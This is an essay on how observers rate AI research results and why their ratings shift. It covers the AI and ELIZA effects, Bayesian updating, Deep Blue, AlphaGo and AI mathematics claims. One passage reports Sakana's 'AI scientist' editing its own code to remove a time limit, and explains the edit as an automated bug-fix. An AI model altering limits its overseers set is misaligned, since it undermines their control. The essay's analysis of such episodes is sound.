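# How people judge the significance of AI research results, and why the judgements shift

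## What is being judged when an AI result is called major or minor

Scientists, journalists, investors and governments have to decide how much it matters when an artificial intelligence (AI) system proves a theorem, proposes a drug or changes someone's mind in a debate. Their ratings differ and change over time. Many observers rate a result lower after it arrives than they had said they would. Psychology and the theory of evidence both bear on whether that shift is a mistake. The question also matters in practice, because people base their expectations about the future of AI partly on these ratings.

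A small disagreement in October 2026 concerned whether the mathematical problems an AI had solved were important. OpenAI had just released papers by an unreleased AI model on 372 open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered mathematicians' first responses. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field, group theory, on the list. Others, he wrote, still played down whatever the AI had solved in their own areas as "actually not so important", whereas he had "already passed that stage".

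The word "stage" implies that low ratings are a reaction people get over, and Wu may be right. But the people he mentions were rating problems in their own fields, which they presumably know better than he does, and a list of 372 problems will contain some minor ones. Nobody can tell whether he is right without first asking each rater what they meant by "important".

### Six questions inside one word

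A person who calls an AI result significant may mean that it is correct, that it is new, that it was hard to get, that the AI got it without help, that it is useful, or that it is evidence of what the AI could do elsewhere. These are separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

Correctness comes first, since a wrong result usually leaves little to rate. Mathematics has the strictest test. A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Even then, a person has to confirm that the coded statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026), four days after the October release, that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release's formal proofs.

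Novelty is hard to establish, because "open" often means only that the people who keep a list of problems know of no solution. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that one of these problems turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts the entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems by how much people helped and by what the literature already contained. Among the entries where people helped little and nobody knew of comparable work at the start, someone later found comparable work for about three in ten.

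People judge a result partly by how hard the problem was, but the number of years a problem has stood open is a poor guide to its difficulty. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao cautions that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. Experts misjudge difficulty too. The research institute Epoch AI tests AI systems on a list of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, one of the list's three editors, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that problems have often turned out to be easier than mathematicians thought, after somebody found a short and elegant proof. He expects that he may have to revise some of the list's difficulty ratings for the same reason. But a short solution makes a problem look easy even if the solution was hard to find.

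How much of a result counts as the AI's work depends on how credit is divided, and the rules for this are unsettled. Until 16 September 2026, Epoch AI marked a problem as solved by AI only if the system had worked completely autonomously, and counted every other solution as human. It changed the policy after several cases in which people had steered an AI system more actively. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that it also matters how much mathematics the system starts with. A system with access to the whole literature must go beyond everything known to discover anything, while an imagined "MathZero" would start with only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest. In April 2026, the same paper found no generally accepted case of an AI system making a mathematical discovery on its own, apart from searches through narrow, predetermined spaces. By July,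 Epoch AI was writing of "significant autonomous contributions".

An AI system can also produce valuable results without scientific autonomy. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, and its database covers more than 200 million proteins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls AlphaFold 2 a qualitative advance but says this kind of prediction does not amount to scientific autonomy, because people generally define the problem, choose the training data and set the measure of success.

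"Use" covers both practical application and understanding. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, yet he called the day of their release one of the biggest in mathematical history. He expects applications to follow if people come to understand the ideas, but a proof does not guarantee that understanding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but that it had so far taught them very little. Peter Woit writes in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit by solving problems, but that solved problems are a proxy for the new understanding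 they really want. Someone who held that view ten years ago can call an unreadable proof minor today without having changed her standard.

For anyone trying to predict the course of AI, a result matters mostly as a sample of what the system can do, so its significance depends on how the sample was drawn. In August 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, complained that OpenAI had reported the problems its Astra model solved but not those it failed to solve, "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI built its list partly to supply the missing denominator. But the list is also skewed, because it includes only problems whose answers a program can check. It would accept a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, but not a proof. Dan Romik, another of the editors, therefore warns that even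 success on the hardest problems would not mean that AI had overtaken people in mathematical research as a whole.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that claims about a system's "capabilities" extrapolate from finite test sets, and that they remain unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system produces its outputs. Teachers trust students' exam marks without a theory of the brain, but they have long experience of how those marks relate to other abilities in people. There is much less experience of this kind with a new kind of machine, so part of Bender's objection stands even for a reader who finds her demand too strict.

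In an invented case, some of the six answers can suggest that a result is major and others that it is minor. An AI system reports that a cheap, long-approved heart drug kills a fungus that infects hospital patients. Three laboratories repeat the test and agree, and nobody had reported the effect before. The system's work was to rank 4,000 approved drugs, which a technician could have done in half a year. People chose the fungus, supplied the list of drugs and ran the tests. A hospital pharmacist calls the result major because it will save lives. A computer scientist calls it minor because she can learn little from a ranked list about whether the system could plan a research programme. Neither is biased, and they would agree on the answer to each of the six questions. They disagree only about which answers to count.

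Real results can be rated just as unevenly. Leech and colleagues rated several of the October papers under separate headings. For one on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, they rated the significance "unprecedented if true" and the practicality "none".

### Discounting, and the dates that depend on it

If the computer scientist had said a year earlier that any new treatment found by a machine would impress her, her low rating would be an example of *discounting*, which means rating a result as less significant than one's own earlier standard implied. The term is not a criticism. She may have since learnt that ranking drugs is easier than she thought, or she may simply dislike the outcome.

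Detecting discounting requires knowing what standard people held before a result, and they seldom write it down. Epoch AI's list is an exception, because its editors placed each problem in one of four tiers before anyone had solved it. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area as a typical piece of work. A "major advance" would get the attention of the median person in a broad area, such as number theory. The median mathematician would want to know about a "breakthrough" even from outside the area. When several tiers seemed plausible, the editors leaned towards the lower one because, Epoch AI explains, it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after its solution. This is prudent, but it makes downgrades rarer, so a lack of them on this list would be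 weak evidence that mathematicians do not discount.

The first problem on the list that AI solved came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had put it in the lowest tier and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard speciality journal. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that he then planned to write up the AI solution for publication. This largely matched his prediction, but it is only one case, and he was judging a problem he had proposed himself.

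Ratings of single results influence expectations about much larger events. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes it as AI that could surpass humans in basically all cognitive tasks, a much more demanding standard. Two people who agree on every fact may therefore expect AGI in different years, so a forecast is hard to use unless it includes a definition.

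A *timeline* is a person's or group's probability distribution over when transformative AI or AGI will arrive. Someone might give transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 80 per cent by 2100, leaving 20 per cent for later or never. The single year that newspapers quote is usually the middle of such a distribution. Of the six questions, the one about other tasks is the most directly relevant to a timeline. The pharmacist can call the heart drug a major result without changing her timeline.

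### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

The best-known explanation for low ratings is the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Alan Turing described something close to it in 1948. In his report "Intelligent Machinery", quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), he argued that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. An observer who can explain and predict its behaviour has "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may disagree about the same object only because one of them has found out its rules. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, to judge his 1950 test, because he expected experts to explain the intelligence away.

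Later remarks became slogans. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox": other fields absorb AI's successes, and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand a system, they often regard it as "just computation".

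Writers tend to quote these remarks together, but they describe different things. Turing and Brooks describe how an observer's view of a machine changes once the observer learns how it works. McCorduck's paradox can arise without anyone changing their mind. Speech recognition, for example, began as a core AI problem and became ordinary engineering once it worked. If successes stop counting as AI, the field will look unsuccessful even when people judge each one fairly. The observations are shrewd, but none of the four people who made them counted how often these things happened, and most had a stake in AI's reputation.

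*Moving the goalposts* means replacing a stated standard with a harder one after it has been met, without a reason that one would have accepted beforehand. The standard example is chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that the machine had relied on brute force and understood nothing, and many writers call this moving the goalposts. But some critics had rejected chess as a test decades earlier. Turing was at first content with it, and Gonçalves recounts that Turing's critics dismissed the game as rule-bound. Two of them, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, asked in 1949 for a command of human language instead. Someone who agreed with them and was unimpressed by Deep Blue was not moving the goalposts. The same person would find it harder to justify being unimpressed today, when machines converse fluently. Gonçalves asks who, before that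 happened, would have claimed that learning and using language takes no intelligence.

People also err in the opposite direction, by seeing more mind in a program than is there. This tendency is called the *ELIZA effect*, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1966. ELIZA held typed conversations in English using, as Bender explains, a small set of rules. Some swapped "I" for "you" and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" drew the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to a keyword. If the user typed "everybody", for example, ELIZA could ask who in particular the user was thinking of. Its best-known version imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' words back to them, a role that requires hardly any knowledge of the world. Users nonetheless began to credit the program with understanding.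 Weizenbaum wrote ten years later that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people.

The evidence from ELIZA is mostly anecdotal. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would have confused the program, to keep the illusion going, which looks more like play than false belief. The effect also appears in people who know they are typing to a simple program, which is hard to reconcile with Turing's idea that knowing the rules removes the temptation to see intelligence in a machine.

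Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. When an observer is impressed by a research result but lowers her rating after learning how the system produced it, she may be showing the AI effect or recovering from the ELIZA effect. The lower rating alone is not enough to determine which.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

We can use theory to work out when a lower rating follows from what an observer has learnt, but to find out how often real observers are in that position, we need dated records of cases that include an earlier standard, a result and a later rating. Such records can prove that a particular person changed a standard. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, because people retell striking reversals but not steady judgements. The records also rarely isolate a cause.

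Experiments can isolate the effect of stated authorship. In a *label experiment*, people rate identical work labelled as either human-made or AI-made, so any gap in the ratings must come from the label. The related *disclosure penalty* is the drop in rating when people learn that AI made or helped to make a work. Neither gap is necessarily an error, because authorship can carry information, such as whether anybody checked the work. Results from volunteers who spend two minutes on a short text also may not apply to a specialist assessing a proof in her own field.

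Specialists are best placed to say what was new or hard, and their ratings and statements come closest to the judgements in dispute. But they also disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's three editors have different tastes, and one of them, Daniel Litt, admits that he does not care for some of the problems on their own list. Bloom adds that the importance of a solution may take decades to become evident. Experts are therefore likely to disagree in the first week, even if none of them is biased.

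Forecasts recorded in advance guard against *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe, once the outcome is known, that one had expected it. In his commentary on Epoch AI's list, which launched in July 2026, Romik predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but thought that any breakthrough proofs in that time would be fairly short and would lean heavily towards counterexamples. In October, Leech and colleagues classed only 21 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples, and the zeta-function paper ran to 199 pages. If the proofs hold, Romik was right to expect a dramatic result but too cautious about the length and kind of proofs AI would produce. A forecast like his tests a person's understanding of what AI can do. It can reveal discounting only if the forecaster also wrote down beforehand how significant such results would be.

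## Theory: when is it right to lower one's assessment?

Probability theory determines how far new evidence should move a belief, so it can show when a lower rating of an AI result is justified. It applies to only one of the six meanings of "significant", namely what a result implies about AI's abilities in other areas and therefore about AI's future.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule is then:

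new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an economist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. Her odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An AI system then solves a famous problem in chemistry. She thinks this had a 60 per cent chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2035 and a 30 per cent chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives 0.5, or a probability of 33 per cent.

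A month later she learns that the system used a narrow method, working through a list of candidates of a kind that exists for few other problems. She thinks a success of that kind was almost as likely without early transformative AI (20 per cent) as with it (24 per cent). The ratio of 1.2 replaces the earlier 2 because it is based on a fuller description of the same event. Her odds become 0.3 and her probability 23 per cent, which is ten points lower than before, although she has made no mistake.

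She is still slightly above 20 per cent. To end up below it, she would have to think that a narrow success was *less* likely if transformative AI is coming early than if it is not. A critic who treats a narrow success as a sign that AI is making no progress is making this stronger claim, which needs a separate argument.

Something similar happened in 2024 with the "AI scientist", a program from the Japanese company Sakana that writes computer-science papers. It attracted attention because it had edited its own code to remove a time limit, which sounds like a machine escaping control. Scott Alexander's blog post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the details. The program's coding tool sends error messages to a language model, which writes a fix. Here the error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit. A system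 with no tendency to seek power would be about as likely to do this as one with such a tendency, so the likelihood ratio falls close to 1.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the chemistry result, the economist could have listed the possible outcomes and what she would believe after each.

| Outcome | Chance if transformative AI is early | Chance if it is not | Overall chance | Her belief in early arrival afterwards |
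|---|---|---|---|---|
| No success | 40% | 70% | 64% | 12.5% |
| Success by a narrow route | 24% | 20% | 20.8% | 23% |
| Success by a broad route | 36% | 10% | 15.2% | 47% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by the overall chances, average exactly 20 per cent, which is where she started. Any consistent set of numbers has this property, called *conservation of expected evidence*. If she could foresee that her belief would rise on average, she should have raised it already.

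It follows that a person cannot consistently plan to treat failure as informative but success as uninformative. If both kinds of success would leave the economist at 20 per cent, a failure must leave her there too. But the two changes in her estimate can differ in size. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a system will pass a test can reasonably change her view very little when it passes, provided that she would have changed it a lot if it had failed. "I expected that" is therefore a fair reply from someone who wrote the expectation down, but it is less convincing from someone relying on memory, because of hindsight bias.

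The same rule applies to enthusiasts. Someone who counts every solved problem as a sign of AGI, and every unsolved one as a matter of time, has also planned to update in only one direction.

The rule also applies when the route becomes known. The economist can justifiably lower her estimate from 33 to 23 per cent on hearing "narrow" only because she would have raised it to 47 per cent on hearing "broad". If she would have found a reason to lower it either way, she did not really believe the 33 per cent estimate.

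Bayes' rule can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, but it does not supply the probabilities. Nobody can measure how likely a chemistry result was in a world where transformative AI comes early, and a person who wants to be unimpressed can always choose a low likelihood ratio, such as 1.2, after seeing the result.

### Four tests for a downgrade

The following tests are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has validated them as a measuring instrument. They are meant to make it harder to choose a convenient likelihood ratio after the fact.

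1. Did the person state the standard in advance?
2. Does the new reason separate the hypotheses, or would it hold equally well whichever of them were true?
3. Would the person apply the same reason to a human who had done the same thing?
4. Does the person name a result that would count?

Stating a standard in advance protects well against motivated reasoning, but someone who has not done so may still be honest. People sometimes discover what they care about only when a machine comes close to it. The blog post *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) gives an example from a seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student who knew some of her friends only through text realised she had always assumed that she and a friend would meet if either of them travelled nearby. She had never put this into words because she had never needed to with human friends.

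The question about separating hypotheses is a plain-language version of the likelihood ratio. A complaint that would apply to every machine that could ever succeed has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's assessment.

The comparison with humans guards against what the philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence. For example, a critic may fault a program for relying on remembered cases even though human experts do the same. But the same performance can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. A person who plays chess well can almost certainly also hold a conversation, because nearly all people can, but we have no such background knowledge about a new machine.

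To judge when it is right to lower an assessment, *Summits and Goalposts* uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between revisions that predict something new and revisions that only accommodate old observations. When the orbit of Uranus deviated from Newton's predictions, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position and found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already observed. The post regards the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as a revision of the Neptune kind. AI systems scored about 5 per cent on the first version at the start and about 80 per cent in late 2024. Two harder versions followed, each with a stated account of what it measured.

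This defence works only if passing each version changes one's assessment of AI. When the post appeared, leading models scored below 1 per cent on the third version. Anyone who treats such low scores as evidence against AI's generality must also treat high scores as evidence for it, whatever a fourth version may show.

### Deep Blue

Many commentators dismissed Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov in May 1997 because the machine only searched "blindly" through possible moves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but thought its blind search was a bad reason for saying so. He argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that any real explanation of intelligence must refer to smaller pieces of behaviour that are not themselves intelligent. A brain, for example, consists of neurons that do not individually understand chess.

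McDermott also attacked the comparison with people. Deep Blue examined 200 million move sequences a second, and commentators were sure that grandmasters did not search this way. McDermott tended to agree, but pointed out that the only evidence was what grandmasters notice themselves doing. A grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. We would call this insight, because the right comparison "just occurs" to him. If a computer did the same, we would see it go through all 10,000 positions and call the search blind. The complaint about blind search could therefore apply to grandmasters too, and because it would apply to any intelligent machine, it does not help us choose between the hypotheses.

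McDermott's own reason was that Deep Blue was narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. This is evidence against general machine intelligence being near, since one would expect more breadth if it were. He also admitted telling his students a year earlier that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. Deep Blue's win gave him good reason to expect faster progress in chess, even if it was little evidence about machines that can do everything.

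John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had long had a different complaint, that chess programs relied on brute force. The Usenet post *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) recounts a dinner at which he said he had become dissatisfied as programs came to depend on it. This account is second-hand, but his own papers confirm the view. His draft *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989) notes that a machine had just beaten its first grandmaster, using "millions of times" as much computation as the grandmaster did. Eight years later he objected to Deep Blue in almost the same words.

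McCarthy gave a specific reason in a talk from the same year, *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), which discussed an endgame that programs of the day solved by brute force in three to twenty seconds. A human player sees that the white king can walk round the pawns and capture one from behind. If the king starts further away, the capture takes 14 moves instead of 10. A person finds this no harder, but a program that searches move by move has to look further ahead. McCarthy anticipated the reply that human brains also use brute force without knowing it, and used this kind of example to answer it.

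McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), a review of a book on computer chess, appeared in *Science* a month after the match. It compares chess programming to what genetics would have been if geneticists had concentrated on breeding "racing Drosophila", which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies. McCarthy listed three human methods that programs would need for harder problems. Early chess programs had used two of them, discarding unpromising moves and rejecting moves that resembled ones already found to be bad, but later programs replaced both with computing power. The third was dividing a position into parts, which the programs of 1997 did not do. He imagined a board of 8 by 32 squares, on which people would play almost as well as usual but existing programs could not search deeply. He also proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a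 move on a standard machine.

McCarthy therefore passes all four tests fairly well. He stated his standard years earlier, gave a reason to think the method would not transfer, tried to show that people do something different, and named results that would impress him. He was not hostile to machine chess. Meyer recalls in *John McCarthy* that McCarthy accepted a bet in 1968 that a computer would beat the chess player David Levy within ten years, and lost it.

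McCarthy is also credited with a complaint about the AI effect, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Meyer heard him say it, but O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found no written attribution to him before 2011, though similar sayings by others go back to 1971. Some accounts add that McCarthy did not consider the dismissal of Deep Blue a good example of the AI effect. In the column usually cited for the complaint, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Moshe Vardi reports that McCarthy was "rather dismissive" of Deep Blue and that he complained about the treatment of AI's successes, but Vardi does not connect the two. Still, the view fits McCarthy's record, because he had never said that winning at chess would be enough and so had no standard to abandon.

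### AlphaGo

McCarthy also left a standard for judging the next famous match, which was in Go. In 1989 he judged the best Go program to be about twenty levels below the human champion, while the best chess program was three levels below. A Go position can allow up to 361 moves, against about 40 in chess, so examining them all was hopeless. He expected strong play to need investigations "of a totally different kind", and thought it was vital to divide the board into groups of stones.

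In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo still searched, but it used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to pick out promising moves and judge positions. McCarthy had regretted that programs no longer discarded moves early, and AlphaGo restored this in a learnt form. Its designers did not program it to divide the board into groups. Either the networks learnt something equivalent or Go never required it, in which case McCarthy had misjudged the test. McCarthy had died in 2011, but anyone who had dismissed Deep Blue for his reasons should have rated AlphaGo considerably higher. Dismissing AlphaGo as "brute force" too would have been inconsistent with the standard stated in advance.

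There was a better reason for restraint. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asks for whom it is challenging. Go is hard for people, but Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades, which people find easy, is much harder for machines because it takes acting, language and an understanding of other minds. A machine on its way to general intelligence should be improving at such things too, so success at charades would help distinguish between the hypotheses. The drawback of this standard is that machines can come to meet it. They now use language fluently, so a person who relied on charades in 2021 has to say how much of the remaining gap is due to more than the lack of a body.

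AlphaGo's significance for other tasks also depends on whether its methods transfer to them. Bender objects that people apply the term "artificial intelligence" to unrelated technologies, including programs for chess, Go, translation and the shapes of proteins. If they are unrelated, success at Go is no evidence about the others. But Mitchell, who is not an AI enthusiast, notes that deep neural networks underlie all the major AI advances of the preceding decade, from game playing to translation and protein folding. Deep Blue's chess search did not apply to such a wide range of tasks. With hindsight, AlphaGo justified a larger update than Deep Blue, though more because of its method than because it won.

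### Three explanations of the shifting standard

Alexander lists more such episodes in the essay that discusses Sakana. People said they would believe in machine intelligence when a program could converse, win at chess, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, write poetry or prove new theorems. Programs did these things, at least in some form, and few people changed their minds. He offers three explanations. Mimicking intelligence without having it may be unexpectedly easy. Our egos may be so fragile that we will always refuse to credit a machine with intelligence. Or intelligence may always consist of processes that do not look intelligent, so that it seems magical only until we see how it works.

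Alexander endorses all three explanations but leans towards the last. He tends to see a single advance as a mere trick, but the whole series looks to him more like "culpable moving of goalposts". The essay is loose as history because, apart from Alan Turing, it names none of the people who set the standards, and it does not show that the same people later dropped them. But whether a downgrade is justified depends on which explanation applies.

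If mimicry is easy, each downgrade can be correct, because each success showed that a test was weaker than people had thought. For example, some scientists suggested that a language model had passed the pronoun test because the test sentences were in its training data. This objection was reasonable and could be checked with new sentences. According to Alexander, nobody now doubts that language models handle pronouns, so the objection no longer applies, although one can still doubt that pronouns were ever a good measure of understanding. Someone who keeps discovering that her tests were weak should also start to doubt her ability to predict what will be hard for machines, and even small updates can add up.

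Wounded pride, by contrast, never justifies lowering an assessment. If it influences people's judgements, they will rate the same work lower when they believe a machine did it, which experiments can test.

The idea that intelligence can be broken down into simple parts generalizes McDermott's 1997 argument. It implies that finding "only search" or "only statistics" inside a system is no reason to lower one's assessment, since we would find something like that in any intelligent system. But a mechanism can still have real limitations. Deep Blue was limited because its steps depended on having about 40 moves to consider, not because the steps were simple.

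### What passing or failing a test shows

Mitchell makes the most careful case that successes on tests mislead. Researchers name their tests after the abilities they hope to measure, such as the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs outscored people on such tests, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The people they outscored were typically paid online workers, and the tests covered only limited versions of the abilities in their titles. Many tests also contained statistical patterns that let programs find the right answers without the skill being tested.

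She takes the idea from McDermott, who in 1976 mocked researchers for calling a part of their program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they name it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Two decades later, he also warned against a bad argument for underrating a program. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms of the kind McDermott mocked were common and increasing in descriptions of language models.

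Mitchell also warns of what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that every improvement is progress along a single path to general AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Enthusiasts who make this assumption haven't said which results would count as progress towards general AI and which wouldn't, so calling a particular success a step towards it conveys no information.

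Failures can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what a system does in practice. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite it because of nerves. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applies the distinction to machines that fail in ways humans don't, and asks when such failures reflect a deep difference from humans and when they are superficial.

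Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away successes. In one of their examples, an earlier study had found that people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

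This defence can also go too far. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models were bad at. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible. But if a defender can blame every failure on some other demand of the task, no failure can count as evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, as with the nested sentences, or by examining the model's internal workings.

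The two warnings are compatible because they apply to different kinds of tests. Suppose 95 per cent of systems with an ability pass a test, but so do 80 per cent of those without it, because the test has shortcuts. A pass multiplies the odds that a system has the ability by only about 1.2, while a failure divides them by four. On another test, which also makes heavy demands unrelated to the ability, 30 per cent of systems with the ability pass and 2 per cent of those without it. A pass on this test multiplies the odds by 15, while a failure reduces them by less than a third. People can therefore legitimately give success and failure different weights, as long as the difference follows from the test and they state it beforehand.

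Millière and Rathkopf call a second bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it succeeds in a different way from people. They contrast a program that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learnt a general method of addition unlike ours. Only the first lacks competence, because it fails on new sums that the second can solve. Human thought is arguably the only undisputed example of competence we have, and they accept it as a starting point for research, but not as a necessary condition. McCarthy was not a chauvinist by their criterion, because his imaginary wide chessboard tested whether the method was general.

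### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Critics often cite this as a reason to discount whatever it produces.

The argument is strongest where human writing already contains the behaviour in question. Alexander recalls that when he studied philosophy, around 2004, a popular view was that if a computer claimed to be conscious without anyone having programmed it to, the claim was probably true. Raw language models make this claim constantly, and few people believe them. This revision is sound, though it resembles moving the goalposts. The philosophers had not imagined a machine that learns to imitate human text from billions of sentences written by conscious beings. Such a machine will say that it is conscious whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

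The argument is much weaker against a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem. The model may have drawn heavily on existing work, but it cannot have copied the proof. People also knew how these models learn before the proof appeared, so that is not new information that could justify lowering their rating afterwards. Anyone who thought next-word prediction made such a proof unlikely now has evidence against that view.

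In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander adds that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. According to one influential theory, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text. The model represented its position in the line as a helix in six dimensions and compared quantities by rotating it. Training on prediction produced this mechanism, but nobody could have guessed it from the words "next-token prediction".

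The comparison with brains rests on a theory that may be wrong, and Alexander grants that some differences between the algorithms might be important. He shows that we cannot tell from a model's training goal what kind of mechanism it has learnt. Finding out whether the mechanism is general still requires experiments with new problems and research on models' internals. A critic can make "it only predicts the next word" a testable hypothesis by naming a task that such a system will be unable to do.

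## Case records: mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI went from medal-standard answers in a school contest to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Each step brought a claim, an attempt to check it and some objections, so we can see which objections held up as the results improved. Because commentators picked out these vivid cases after the fact, we can't use them to estimate how often people discount AI results.

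### From a school contest to an open conjecture

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) compares it with AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system. The year before, AlphaProof had solved three problems, including one that only 5 of 609 contestants solved, and a separate DeepMind geometry program had solved a fourth. AlphaProof worked in Lean and had to prove from scratch any theorem missing from Lean's library. Deep Think, a general-purpose model, could cite known theorems, as mathematicians do. Lee Kyu-hwan, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, compared AI at that point to a bright graduate student.

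A contest medal is weak evidence of research ability because contest problems already have solutions. This objection is fair because it applies equally to human medallists, many of whom never do research, and because it implies a clear alternative test, solving a problem that nobody had solved.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

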